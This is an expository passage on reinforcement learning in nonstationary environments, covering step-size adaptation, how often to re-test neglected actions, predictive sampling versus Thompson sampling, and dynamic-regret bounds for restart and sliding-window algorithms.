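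The study is too small to support a general rule that the step size needn't depend on the rate of change. It covers two resampling rates, one size of environment, one discount factor and a table with 30 entries. The seven boosts it tests also have a large gap between 0.0006 and 0.01, so it locates the best boost only roughly in that range. It gives stronger evidence that the two settings have different effects and that a designer should tune them together.

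### Learning the step size

Richard Sutton's 1992 algorithm, incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), adjusts the step size during learning. This is useful outside the laboratory, where an agent can't try dozens of combinations of settings and keep the best. The step size determines how fast old readings lose their weight, so IDBD in effect learns how quickly to discount them.

For the thermostat, let $\Delta_t = o_{t+1} - m_t$ be the error in predicting the next reading from the current estimate, leaving out the shrinking by φ. The algorithm writes the step size as $\alpha = e^{\beta}$, which keeps it positive, and makes three updates after each reading:

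$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \kappa\,\Delta_t\,h, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow e^{\beta}, \qquad h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\Delta_t$$

The tracker then uses the new α to update its estimate. The constant κ controls how fast the step size itself changes, and $h$ is a fading record of recent errors. (The main text of Kumar and colleagues' monograph misprints the rule for $h$, but its appendix has the correct version.)

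If the latest error has the same sign as the recent ones, the estimate lags the target and the product $\Delta_t h$ is positive, so the step size rises. If the signs differ, the estimate has probably overshot, and the step size falls. Suppose α is 0.1, κ is 0.01 and $h$ starts at zero. An error of 1 sets $h$ to about 0.1. A second error of 1 then raises the step size by 0.1 percent, while an error of −1 would lower it by the same proportion. For a target with φ = 1, successive errors are uncorrelated at the best step size, so these changes cancel out on average and the step size stays near that value.

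Kumar and colleagues adapted IDBD to their tracker with limited memory. In a simulation with φ = 0.95, the adapted version converged to the best step size under the memory limit, while the standard version converged to a different step size and had a larger error. The standard version treats the rounding noise as fixed, but with limited memory that noise depends on the step size.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Their correction requires knowing φ, a requirement the algorithm was supposed to remove, although they argue that with real rounding an agent might not have to calculate the correction. They also don't count the memory needed to store α, β and $h$. In both IDBD simulations, the tracker follows a single number that it observes at every step, so they don't show that the method would work for action values, where the agent's choices determine which entries it updates.

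### Tracking in a world that doesn't change

Tracking can be better than converging even when the environment doesn't change. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) show this in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* with a small example, the Black and White problem, where a tracking learner can outperform every algorithm that converges. They report the same advantage in a larger application to computer Go.

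A fixed world has a fixed best solution, but the learner may be too small to store it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of predicting a bit with an unknown flip probability. Suppose that the probability is 0.1 in three cases out of four and 0.9 in the fourth. The average chance of a flip is then 0.3.

| Agent | Correct predictions on average |
|---|---|
| Settles on one answer, always 0 or always 1 | 50% |
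| Has one bit of memory and predicts a repeat of the latest bit | 70% |
| Has ample memory and learns the flip probability | 90% |

The agent with ample memory eventually finishes learning, and then only has to look at the latest bit. The agent with one bit of memory does best to keep overwriting it with whatever it has just seen. It has to do this forever, even though nothing about the world has changed, and it loses 20 percentage points if it stops.

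In a more realistic case from the monograph, a neural network predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. A large network can learn both seasonal patterns and then stop learning, but a network too small to hold both does better to relearn each pattern when its season arrives. Whether the prices seem to be a moving target therefore depends on the size of the network.

Tracking also makes step-size adaptation more valuable. Sutton and colleagues found that IDBD, a step-size adaptation method, had a large long-term effect on performance in the Black and White problem, but only a small effect on a similar problem where the learner could converge. Because a tracking learner never converges, it keeps benefiting from a well-chosen step size after a converging learner would have stopped.

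Kumar and colleagues build their definition of the continual learning problem on this idea. The agent should maximise its long-run average reward, $\bar r_\pi$, within the limits of its computing resources:

$$\max_\pi\ \bar r_\pi \quad \text{subject to a computational constraint}$$

The limit applies to each time step. Without it, an agent could store its whole history and retrain from scratch after every observation, so it would never have to choose what to forget. The limit prevents the agent from reprocessing its growing history, so it has to act on a summary of fixed size. Kumar and colleagues leave the type of limit open because the scarce resource might be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors. In most of their analysis, they assume a fixed number of arithmetic operations per step.

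For their mathematical results, they replace this with a limit on information. The entropy of $U_t$, the agent's summary of its history, must not exceed a capacity $C$, which is one bit in the bit-flipping example. They prove that for prediction problems scored by the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the outcome, the summary can't improve the average score over an uninformed guess by more than its entropy, and so by no more than $C$.

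Designers can use the objective to weigh remembering against relearning, but not to calculate the best agent. Kumar and colleagues expect exact solutions to be infeasible to compute even in simple environments. The constraint hardly matters in the small redrawn-row environment, where a Q-learner's average reward depends mainly on how it sets its step size and how often it retries neglected actions.

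## How often should a learner re-test old knowledge?

An agent must retry a neglected action to find out whether it has become the best one, but most retries lose reward because nothing has changed. How often the agent should retry depends on how fast the environment changes. In a small enough problem, we can calculate the best frequency exactly.

### The coin-replacement game

Kumar and colleagues study this question with the two-coin game described earlier. The known coin lands heads with probability 0.8. The mystery coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, so a single toss reveals its type, but at each step, with probability $q$, a new mystery coin secretly replaces it.

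Tossing only the known coin earns 0.8 per step on average, and always knowing the mystery coin's type would raise that to 0.9.

Suppose the mystery coin has just landed tails. The agent goes back to the known coin and re-tests the mystery coin every $n$ steps. Half of all new coins are all heads, so a bad mystery coin gives way to a good one with probability $q/2$ per step. While the agent waits for a good coin, it loses reward in two ways:

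- Each failed test earns 0 instead of 0.8, which costs $0.8/n$ per step.
- When a good coin arrives, the agent overlooks it for $n/2$ steps on average and loses 0.2 on each. Good coins arrive at a rate of $q/2$, so this costs $0.2 \times n/2 \times q/2 = 0.05\,qn$ per step.

Testing more often raises the cost of failed tests and lowers the cost of delay. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

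$$\frac{0.8}{n} = 0.05\,qn \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{4}{\sqrt q}, \qquad \text{total} = 0.4\sqrt q$$

Once the agent finds a good coin, it keeps tossing that coin until it gets tails, and loses almost nothing in the meantime. When $q$ is small, the agent spends about half its time doing this, so its average loss is about $0.2\sqrt q$ per step.

If $q$ is 0.001, the agent should re-test about every 126 steps. It then earns about 0.894 per step, which captures most of the gap between 0.8 and 0.9. The exact interval isn't critical: testing twice or half as often costs less than 0.002 per step. A run of heads lasts $2/q$ = 2,000 steps on average, because half of all replacements are also good coins. (Kumar and colleagues give 1,000, which is the average life of a single coin.)

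### When testing stops paying

The approximation assumes that the mystery coin rarely changes between tests. Without that assumption, a test $n$ steps after a tails succeeds with probability $p_n = \left(1-(1-q)^n\right)/2$, and the average reward is

$$0.8 + \frac{0.4\,p_n/q - 0.8}{n + 2p_n/q}$$

| $q$ | $4/\sqrt q$ | Exact best interval | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 400 | 401 | 0.898 |
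| 0.001 | 126 | 128 | 0.894 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 42 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 15 | 0.834 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 15 | 0.808 |
| 0.25 or more | 8 or less | never test | 0.8 |

As change gets faster, a learner should test more often up to a point, and less often beyond it. The chance that a test succeeds can't exceed one half, so even the best-timed test gives up at least 0.3 in expected immediate reward. The run of heads that may follow has to make up for this loss, and when $q$ reaches 0.25, the runs are too short to do so. At $q$ = 0.999, the value Kumar and colleagues use, a toss reveals almost nothing about the next coin, so the best agent ignores the mystery coin.

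If the known coin lands heads with probability $h$, the cutoff is $q = (1-h)/h$. The higher $h$ is, the less the learner can gain from testing, so the cutoff falls to about 0.01 when $h$ is 0.99.

An agent that doesn't know $q$ has to learn it, because the best behaviour when $q$ is 0.001 is very different from the best behaviour when it is 0.999. The agent can distinguish the two values by tossing the mystery coin ten times in a row. All ten tosses agree with probability 99.6 percent if $q$ is 0.001, and 0.2 percent if it is 0.999. The agent gives up about 3 units of reward in total to make these tosses, which has no effect on its long-run average.

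Distinguishing 0.001 from 0.0001 takes thousands of steps, but confusing the two matters much less. An agent that re-tests every 400 steps when it should re-test every 128 still earns 0.889. The serious mistake is to assume that $q$ is large and never toss the mystery coin, because the agent then sees nothing that could correct that assumption.

### Durability of information

The durability of information is how long a fact about the environment stays useful after an agent learns it. In the coin game, durability depends on $q$. Suppose the mystery coin lands tails. If $q$ is 0.001, its chance of landing heads 500 steps later is only 20 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin the agent knows nothing about. If $q$ is 0.999, the chance is almost 50 percent at the next step.

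Exploration means giving up reward now for information that may bring more reward later. The longer a piece of information stays useful, the more reward it is worth giving up to get it. Information doesn't go out of date in a fixed environment, so an exploration method designed for one can ignore how long information lasts. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows that Thompson sampling, one of the most widely used methods, can perform badly in a changing environment because it ignores this.

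At each step, Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean reward for each action from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. The agent explores actions it is unsure about because they sometimes get high draws. In a coin game from Liu and colleagues, the known coin lands heads 99 percent of the time and $q$ is 0.99. On about half of all steps, Thompson sampling draws "all heads" for the mystery coin and therefore tosses it. It earns at most 0.75 per step, while an agent that always tosses the known coin earns 0.99.

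In a harsher version, there are many mystery coins and only 1 percent of new ones are all heads. With enough coins, at least one nearly always gets a draw of "all heads", so the agent almost never tosses the known coin and earns at most 0.02. The agent does badly because of how it acts on its beliefs, which are correct throughout, so better estimates of the current rewards wouldn't help.

When the environment changes slowly, Thompson sampling does much better. In the game with $q$ = 0.001 and a known coin at 0.8, the chance of an "all heads" draw $k$ steps after a failed test is about $qk/2$. The agent therefore waits an average of $\sqrt{\pi/q}$ = 56 steps before testing again. It tests more than twice as often as it should but still earns about 0.891, compared with 0.894 for the best interval.

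### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, predictive sampling, which takes durability into account. At each step, the agent:

1. draws a complete sequence of future rewards for every action from its current beliefs
2. works out what it would expect each action to earn now if it knew that this future would happen
3. takes the action with the highest expected reward.

If an action changes slowly, its future rewards are good evidence about its present reward, so the estimates in the second step vary widely and the agent explores. The faster the action changes, the weaker this evidence is and the closer the estimates stay to the average. With $q$ = 0.99, the estimate for the mystery coin always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, so it never reaches 0.99 and the agent never tosses that coin.

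Predictive sampling isn't optimal either. With a known coin at 0.8, it keeps tossing the mystery coin for any $q$ up to 0.4, although testing is worthwhile only up to 0.25. Between these values, it earns less than an agent that never tests. When $q$ is very small, it behaves almost exactly like Thompson sampling and also tests too often.

For AR(1) drift, Liu and colleagues derive a simple version of the method. Let $v$ be the variance of the agent's belief about an action's mean reward, and let φ, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_o$ be the drift coefficient, drift noise and observation noise, as in the thermostat example. Thompson sampling draws from a normal distribution with variance $v$. Predictive sampling uses the same mean but a smaller variance:

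$$\tilde v = \frac{\phi^2 v^2}{\phi^2 v + x}, \qquad x = \tfrac12\left(c+\sqrt{c^2+4\phi^2\sigma_d^2\sigma_o^2}\right), \qquad c = \sigma_d^2 + (1-\phi^2)\,\sigma_o^2$$

Suppose the mean rewards and the observation noise both have a variance of 1, and the agent hasn't tried an action for a long time, so $v$ is also 1. Predictive sampling then draws with a variance of 0.56 when φ = 0.9, 0.13 when φ = 0.5, and 0.005 when φ = 0.1. It takes the action with the highest estimate when φ = 0 and is identical to Thompson sampling when φ = 1.

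Both research groups compared predictive sampling with Thompson sampling on bandits with two actions. Kumar and colleagues gave both actions the same φ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and ran each agent for 200 steps. Predictive sampling chose the action with the higher estimate more often and earned more reward at every φ. Its advantage was larger when φ was lower, as one would expect if Thompson sampling wastes steps gathering information that soon becomes outdated.

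Liu and colleagues varied the coefficient φ separately for the two actions, in runs of 1,000 steps. One action had a φ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and the other had one of five values from 0.1 to 0.9. Predictive sampling earned more in every combination. In a run with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, it was ahead from early on, so it wasn't sacrificing short-term reward to do better later. In similar bandits with rewards limited to the range 0 to 1, it also outperformed three methods that discard or discount old data.

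In the comparison with Thompson sampling, both agents were given φ and the noise levels. The difference in reward therefore comes from exploration alone, but the experiments don't show how well predictive sampling would perform if it also had to estimate φ.

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the regret of predictive sampling. The bound is most informative when the environment changes fast. In a game where the known coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, it guarantees that predictive sampling beats random choice if $q$ is above 0.78 and beats Thompson sampling if $q$ is above 0.85. At such values the right policy is to ignore the mystery coin, so the guarantee doesn't cover the harder question of how often to test it.

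### Regret and the unpredictability of the best action

In the coin game, the loss from not knowing the mystery coin's type is proportional to $\sqrt q$. A similar square root appears in a much more general result. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Seungki Min and Daniel Russo prove that the dynamic regret of Thompson sampling is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,|A|\,\bar H} \quad \text{per step}$$

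Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\sigma$ measures how widely rewards vary (at most 1/2 if they lie between 0 and 1). $\bar H$ is the entropy rate of the best action: the average uncertainty about which action is best at a given step for someone who knows which was best at every earlier step. The proof has three parts:

1. At each step, the square of the expected regret is at most $2\sigma^2|A|$ times the information that the step gives about the current best action. Thompson sampling can therefore only lose a lot of reward if it also learns a lot.
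2. The total information gained over $T$ steps can't exceed the entropy of the whole sequence of best actions, which is $T\bar H$.
3. The average squared regret is therefore at most $2\sigma^2|A|\bar H$, and the average regret is at most the square root of that.

The bound depends only on changes in which action is best. Min and Russo illustrate this with two actions whose rewards rise and fall together, as when an outside event makes all of a website's visitors more or less likely to click. The rewards change constantly, but in one simulation of 1,000 steps the best action changed only five times. Regret depended on how quickly the two rewards changed relative to each other and hardly at all on the changes they shared.

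Predictable changes don't add to the bound either. If the best supplier swaps every 100 orders, the entropy rate is zero.

Another of their examples closely resembles the redrawn rows. A news website has 25 slots, and at each step, each slot gets a new article with probability $1/\tau$. Some article changes about every $\tau/25$ steps, but the best one changes only about every $0.54\,\tau$ steps, because most new articles aren't the best. A learner choosing among these articles has an advantage over an agent with redrawn rows, because it can see when an article is new.

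In the coin game with $q$ = 0.001, $\bar H$ is 0.0043 and the bound is 0.066 per step, about seven times Thompson sampling's actual loss. With $q$ = 0.999, the bound is 0.83, which is almost uninformative. For such cases, Min and Russo suggest comparing the agent with a less demanding benchmark, such as the best sequence of actions that switches at most a given number of times.

They also prove that the square root is unavoidable in general. For any number of actions $k$ and any average time $\tau$ between changes of the best action (with $\tau \ge k$), there is a problem in which every agent loses at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{k/\tau}$ per step.

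These results cover problems where actions don't affect how the environment changes, such as choosing advertisements, matching people on a dating site and investing sums too small to move the market. They don't cover Markov decision processes with delayed consequences, where an action helps determine the next state and therefore which actions the agent can test next.

### What to believe about a redrawn row

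When transition probabilities are redrawn, the agent faces the same question about each of 30 rows. If it knows the resampling rate η and the Dirichlet parameters, it can calculate the exact posterior for each row.

Suppose it hasn't tried an action for $k$ steps. The row is unchanged with probability $(1-\eta)^k$, in which case the old belief still holds. Otherwise the row is a fresh draw, about which the agent knows only the prior, meaning the distribution that all rows come from. So the belief becomes

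$$(1-\eta)^k \times \text{old belief} \;+\; \left[1-(1-\eta)^k\right] \times \text{prior}$$

When the agent tries the action again, the outcome is evidence both about the row's probabilities and about its age. To keep track of both, the agent stores a weight $w_j$ for each possible $j$, where $w_j$ is the probability that exactly the last $j$ tries came from the current row. After each new try, it makes three changes:

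1. It multiplies every weight by $(1-\eta)^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps since the previous try, and adds the probability this frees up to $w_0$.
2. If the try led to state $i$, it multiplies each $w_j$ by $(n_{i,j}+0.1)/(j+1)$, where $n_{i,j}$ is the number of times the last $j$ earlier tries led to $i$. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It raises every $j$ by one, to count the new try.

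For example, let η be 0.001. An agent tries an action nine times in quick succession and reaches state A every time. It doesn't try the action again for 100 steps, and when it does, it reaches state B.

| | Chance that the row has changed | Estimated chance of A next | Estimated chance of B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| After nine arrivals at A | about 0 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps later | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
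| After one arrival at B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| After another arrival at B soon afterwards | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

After one surprising outcome, the chance that the row has changed is roughly even, and a second try largely settles whether it has. If that second try had led to A instead, the chance of a change would have dropped to 6 percent.

The chance of a change depends on the length of the gap before the surprise. If the agent had reached B one step after the nine arrivals at A, that chance would have been only about 1 percent. A tracker with a constant step size of 0.2 would lower its estimate for A from 0.91 to 0.73 in both cases, because its update doesn't depend on the gap.

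The rows change independently and each transition is evidence about only one of them, so the agent can keep 30 separate beliefs. This calculation ignores the fact that a change in the goal reward also shows that some row is new.

### From beliefs to actions

An agent with exact beliefs can still do badly if it always takes the action that looks best under its current belief. This happens even in the coin game. After the mystery coin lands tails, its estimated chance of heads rises towards 0.5 but never gets above it, so the agent never tosses that coin again and earns 0.8 forever.

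To do better, the agent has to count what it will learn from an action as part of the action's value. This makes the choice of action a partially observable problem, in which the agent has to plan in terms of the state $s$ and its belief $b$ about all the rows:

$$V(s,b) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, V(s', b')\,\right]$$

Here $b'$ is the belief after the agent sees where the action leads. A test with a low immediate reward can still be the best action if it is likely to lead to a more useful belief.

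In the coin game, the belief is a single number, so we could find the best policy by hand. With 30 rows, the number of possible beliefs is enormous. Even if the agent remembered only the latest outcome for each row and how long ago it happened, up to 1,000 steps, there would be $(10 \times 1{,}000)^{30} = 10^{120}$ combinations.

The problem is much easier if the environment switches among a few recurring modes, like the elevator system with its rush hours. In such an environment, called a hidden-mode Markov decision process, the agent's belief is just one probability per mode, which it updates after each transition from $s$ to $s'$:

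$$b'(n) \;\propto\; \sum_m b(m)\, P_m(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{mn}$$

where $x_{mn}$ is the probability that mode $n$ follows mode $m$. With three traffic modes, the belief has only two free numbers, however many states there are.

Choi and colleagues learned models of this kind with several hundred states and a few modes, while a method for general partially observable problems couldn't finish in a reasonable time. They assumed the number of modes was known and left exploration to future work. Besides learning the model, the agent has to find a good policy. In *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001) do this by splitting the value function into separate components. Their method needed several orders of magnitude less memory and time than a general one.

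Redrawn rows don't have this structure, because the same set of rows practically never returns.

Designers therefore resort to heuristics such as the optimistic boost ζ, which Kumar and colleagues add to every action value at each step. In the coin game, this boost makes the agent re-test the mystery coin without planning. Suppose for simplicity that the known coin pays exactly 0.8 per toss and the agent ignores future rewards (γ = 0). A failed test lowers the mystery coin's value to about $0.8\alpha$ below the known coin's, where α is the step size. This value then rises by ζ per step, so the agent tests the mystery coin again after about $0.8\alpha/\zeta$ steps.

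With a step size of $\alpha$ = 0.2, a boost of 0.0013 gives the best interval for $q$ = 0.001. In general, the best interval is $4/\sqrt q$, which requires a boost of $0.2\,\alpha\sqrt q$. The boost should grow with the rate of change, which agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found for redrawn rows.

But the boost ignores durability. While the agent keeps choosing a good mystery coin, the known coin's boosted value rises too, so the agent goes back to it about every 32 steps. On each visit the agent loses 0.2 in reward and learns nothing, because the known coin never changes. This flaw matters less with redrawn rows, which all have the same resampling rate. There, the boost's main weakness is that it treats all neglected actions alike, including those that couldn't lead anywhere useful even if their rows had changed.

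## What regret can be guaranteed when the amount of change is known?

The optimistic boost is a rule of thumb, but researchers have proved guarantees for a cruder approach, in which the agent discards old data on a schedule. A designer who knows the variation budget $V$, the total size of all changes over $T$ steps, can choose the schedule that minimizes the guaranteed upper bound on dynamic regret.

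### How often to start afresh

Suppose an agent restarts every $W$ steps, which means that it discards everything it has learned and begins again. It then loses reward in two ways:

- **Relearning.** In a fixed process, a good learner's total regret over $W$ steps grows like $\sqrt W$, because the errors in its estimates shrink with the square root of the amount of data. The run contains $T/W$ blocks, so relearning costs about $T/\sqrt W$.
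- **Stale data.** If the process changes by a total of $v$ during a block, the agent's estimates can be wrong by about $v$, which can cost it about $v$ on each of the $W$ steps. Over all blocks, this adds up to $VW$.

The total is therefore about

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt W} + VW$$

The two terms are equal when $W = (T/V)^{2/3}$, and each is then $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For example, with $T$ = 10,000 and $V$ = 10:

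| Steps between restarts, $W$ | Cost of relearning | Cost of stale data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,000 | 250 | 2,250 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 500 | 4,000 | 4,500 |

No learner can beat this rate in general. At the start of every block of $W$ steps, an opponent could secretly make one action better than the others by $1/\sqrt W$. The agent needs about $W$ steps of data to detect such a small advantage, so it loses about $1/\sqrt W$ on a good share of all steps, or about $T/\sqrt W$ in total. Each block adds about $1/\sqrt W$ to the variation, so the $T/W$ blocks together stay within the budget $V$ if $W$ is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$. With this $W$, the agent's loss is again about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Ortner and colleagues note that this rate is already the best possible for bandits, which have only one state.

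Large, rare changes are easier to handle because an agent can notice them. If the process changes $L$ times and the agent restarts promptly after each change, its regret over the resulting $L+1$ blocks is about $\sqrt{(L+1)T}$, or roughly $\sqrt{LT}$. With 10 changes in 10,000 steps, the regret is about 330. An agent that restarts on a schedule without looking for changes can lose up to $W$ steps of reward after each change, so its regret is about $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, with $L$ in place of $V$.

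### Restarts and sliding windows

Most of the algorithms with such guarantees build on UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010 for processes that don't change. It works as follows:

1. The agent estimates every mean reward and transition row from its data.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate, which narrows as the agent tries the action more often. Every process within these intervals counts as plausible.
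3. It finds the plausible process that allows the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that process.
4. When it has doubled its number of tries of some action in some state, it returns to the first step.

The optimism in the third step makes the agent explore. An action it has rarely tried has a wide interval, so that action is excellent in some plausible process. When the agent tries it, either the action turns out to be good or the interval narrows. In a fixed process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$, the regret of UCRL2 is about $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

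Jaksch, Ortner and Auer also covered processes that change at most $L$ times. The agent restarts UCRL2 at steps $i^3/(L+1)^2$, rounded up, for $i$ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With nine changes, the restarts are about 300 steps apart around step 10,000 and 1,200 apart around step 80,000. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

$$65\,(L+1)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,DS\sqrt{A\log(T/\delta)}$$

Instead of restarting, an agent can let old data drop out one step at a time. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, run UCRL2 on only the latest $W$ steps of data. In their algorithm, the agent never keeps a policy for more than $W$ steps, and a change can mislead it only during the current policy and the next one. The changes therefore cost at most $2LW$, and the whole bound is

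$$2LW + 66.12\,\frac{T}{\sqrt W}\,DS\sqrt{A\log(T/\delta)}$$

With the best window, this becomes

$$38.94\left(D^2S^2A\,L\,T^2\log(T/\delta)\right)^{1/3}$$

The bound for windows has lower powers of $D$, $S$ and $A$ than the bound for restarts. This isn't evidence that windows work better, because Gajane and colleagues choose a longer window when the environment is larger and takes longer to learn, while the restart schedule depends only on $L$. They acknowledge that a better schedule might improve the bound for restarts too.

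Both bounds depend on $L$, so they are weak for gradual change. Ortner and colleagues addressed this by replacing $L$ with $V$. Their agent restarts on a similar schedule, with phase $i$ lasting about $i^2/V^2$ steps. It also widens its confidence intervals by the amount that the process varies during the phase. The regret is at most

$$74\,V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,DS\sqrt{A\log(16S^2AT^5/\delta)}$$

For the workshop machine whose repairs slowly fail over 600 steps, $L$ is 600 and $V$ is 1.2, so replacing $L$ with $V$ reduces the factor for change about eightfold. But the theorem requires the agent to know how much the process varies in each phase, which means knowing roughly when it will change.

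### How mixed data can hide a route

Cheung and colleagues wanted a guarantee for an agent that knows only the total $V$. They found that the obvious approach, UCRL2 with a sliding window, can fail in a way that does not occur in bandit problems.

Their example amounts to two rooms, each with a red button and a blue one. At any time, one colour moves the agent to the other room and the other colour does nothing. The colours swap roles every 100 steps. The diameter is always 1, because one press of the right button is enough. Now suppose the agent has a window of 400 steps and happens to act like this:

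| Steps | Button that works | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | blue | presses red in room 1 and stays there |
| 101–200 | red | presses red once and moves to room 2, then presses blue and stays there |
| 201–300 | blue | presses red in room 2 and stays there |
| 301–400 | red | presses red once and moves to room 1, then presses blue and stays there |

In each room, the red button has worked once in 101 tries and the blue button has never worked in 99 tries. The agent estimates from the pooled data that changing rooms takes 101 steps. This estimate was never correct, and it arises only because the data mix two different processes.

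The confidence intervals allow for too little error. Cheung and colleagues prove that even in the most favourable plausible process, the diameter grows at least like $\sqrt{W/\log W}$. Since UCRL2's guarantee is proportional to the diameter, a longer window can make it much worse. The problem doesn't arise in a bandit, where the agent can choose any action at any time. It does little harm when changes are few and abrupt, because most windows contain data from a single process.

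Their remedy is to make the agent more optimistic. The agent widens the confidence region for every transition row by a fixed amount $u$, measured as the sum of absolute differences. With $u$ = 0.2, it can shift another 0.1 of probability towards the other room. Even without the ordinary confidence interval, this raises the assumed chance of crossing from 0.01 to 0.11 and cuts the agent's estimate of the trip to about nine steps.

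The proof considers two cases each time the agent chooses a policy:

- If every current row lies within its widened region, the agent's optimistic plan can't do much worse than one based on the true diameter. The extra optimism costs up to about $Du$ per step.
- Otherwise, some row must have moved by at least $u$ within the window. That uses up part of the variation budget, so it can happen only about $V/u$ times, at a cost of about $W$ steps each time.

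If we leave out $D$, the two regret terms are $Tu$ and $VW/u$. They are equal when $u = \sqrt{VW/T}$, and each is then $\sqrt{VWT}$. Setting this equal to the regret from relearning, $T/\sqrt W$, gives a window of $W = \sqrt{T/V}$ and a total regret of about $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

This rate is worse than $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ by a factor of only $(T/V)^{1/12}$, which is 1.8 when $T/V$ is 1,000, but the agent no longer needs to know the variation in each phase. Ortner and colleagues get the better rate because they widen each interval by the true variation, so the current process is almost always among the plausible ones.

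### Learning action values directly

An agent that doesn't estimate transition rows can't build a misleading model from them. In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore adapted Q-learning to nonstationary processes that run in episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1.

RestartQ-UCB starts every action value at its highest possible level, the number of steps left in the episode. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. After trying an action enough times, the agent adds two bonuses to the average of the action's recent targets, and lowers the action's value to this sum if the sum is smaller. One bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and the other allows for changes in the process since the last restart. At each restart, all values return to their highest level.

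The regret of RestartQ-UCB is about $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}V^{1/3}HT^{2/3}$. Mao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least about $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}V^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ on some problem, so RestartQ-UCB's regret could be reduced by a factor of at most $H^{1/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. That factor is 2 for episodes of eight steps. An early version of the algorithm had to be given the variation between each restart and the next, but a later version needs only the total.

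Their lower bound for processes that run without episodes has $D^{2/3}$ in place of $H^{2/3}$. Its factors follow from the opponent argument. In a fixed process, no learner can guarantee regret much below $\sqrt{DSAW}$ over $W$ steps. If the opponent changes transition rows just enough to force that much regret in every block of $W$ steps, the total regret is $D^{2/3}S^{1/3}A^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

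These bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too weak to be useful in very large environments. Linear function approximation avoids this by describing each state and action with $d$ numerical features and assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm for this setting that discounts old data exponentially. Its regret over $K$ episodes is at most about $d^{5/4}H^2V^{1/4}K^{3/4}$, regardless of the number of states.

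The same paper reports an error in four earlier proofs of a two-thirds rate for linear bandits, which are the one-step version of this problem. To bound the regret from stale data, the proofs assumed that a certain product of matrices is positive semi-definite, which isn't always true. The corrected argument multiplies that bound by about $\sqrt W$, which makes it $VW^{3/2}$. Balancing this against $T/\sqrt W$ gives $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The error invalidates the proofs but doesn't rule out the two-thirds rate.

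The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | What the agent must know | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 with restarts | $L$ | $DSA^{1/2}L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Sliding window (Gajane and colleagues) | $L$ and $T$ | $D^{2/3}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Restarts with wider intervals (Ortner and colleagues) | variation in each phase | $DSA^{1/2}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Sliding window with wider regions (Cheung and colleagues) | $V$ and $T$ | $DS^{2/3}A^{1/2}V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ |
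| Lower bound without episodes (Mao and colleagues) | – | $D^{2/3}S^{1/3}A^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| RestartQ-UCB, in episodes (Mao and colleagues) | $V$ and $T$ | $HS^{1/3}A^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Lower bound in episodes (Mao and colleagues) | – | $H^{2/3}S^{1/3}A^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

### What the bounds imply for redrawn rows

With a resampling rate of η = 0.0001 and 250,000 steps, $L$ is about 750 and the transition part of $V$ is about 1,240. The rate for scheduled restarts, $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, is then 0.14 per step, or 0.17 with $V$ in place of $L$. The rate for promptly detected changes, $\sqrt{LT}$, is 0.055 per step. These figures are below the roughly 0.5 per step that the best policy earns, but they omit all constants and all factors for the size of the environment.

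Suppose the diameter is only 10, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the bound must hold with 95 percent probability. The environment doesn't guarantee either of the first two conditions. Even under these assumptions, the full regret bound is about 6,400 per step for UCRL2 with restarts and about 430 per step for the sliding window. No agent can lose more than 1 per step, so neither bound is informative here. The sliding-window bound would fall below 1 only if changes occurred about once every 50 billion steps.

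The formulas don't give a usable window either. Without constants, the best window is $(T/L)^{2/3}$ = 48 steps, too few to try each of the 30 state-action pairs twice. With the constants of Gajane and colleagues, it is about 24,000 steps, long enough for the average row to change more than twice. A designer would have to find a sensible value by experiment.

These bounds describe the worst case, so the algorithms won't necessarily do badly. The guaranteed regret per step grows as change speeds up and, under a two-thirds rate, doubles when η rises eightfold.

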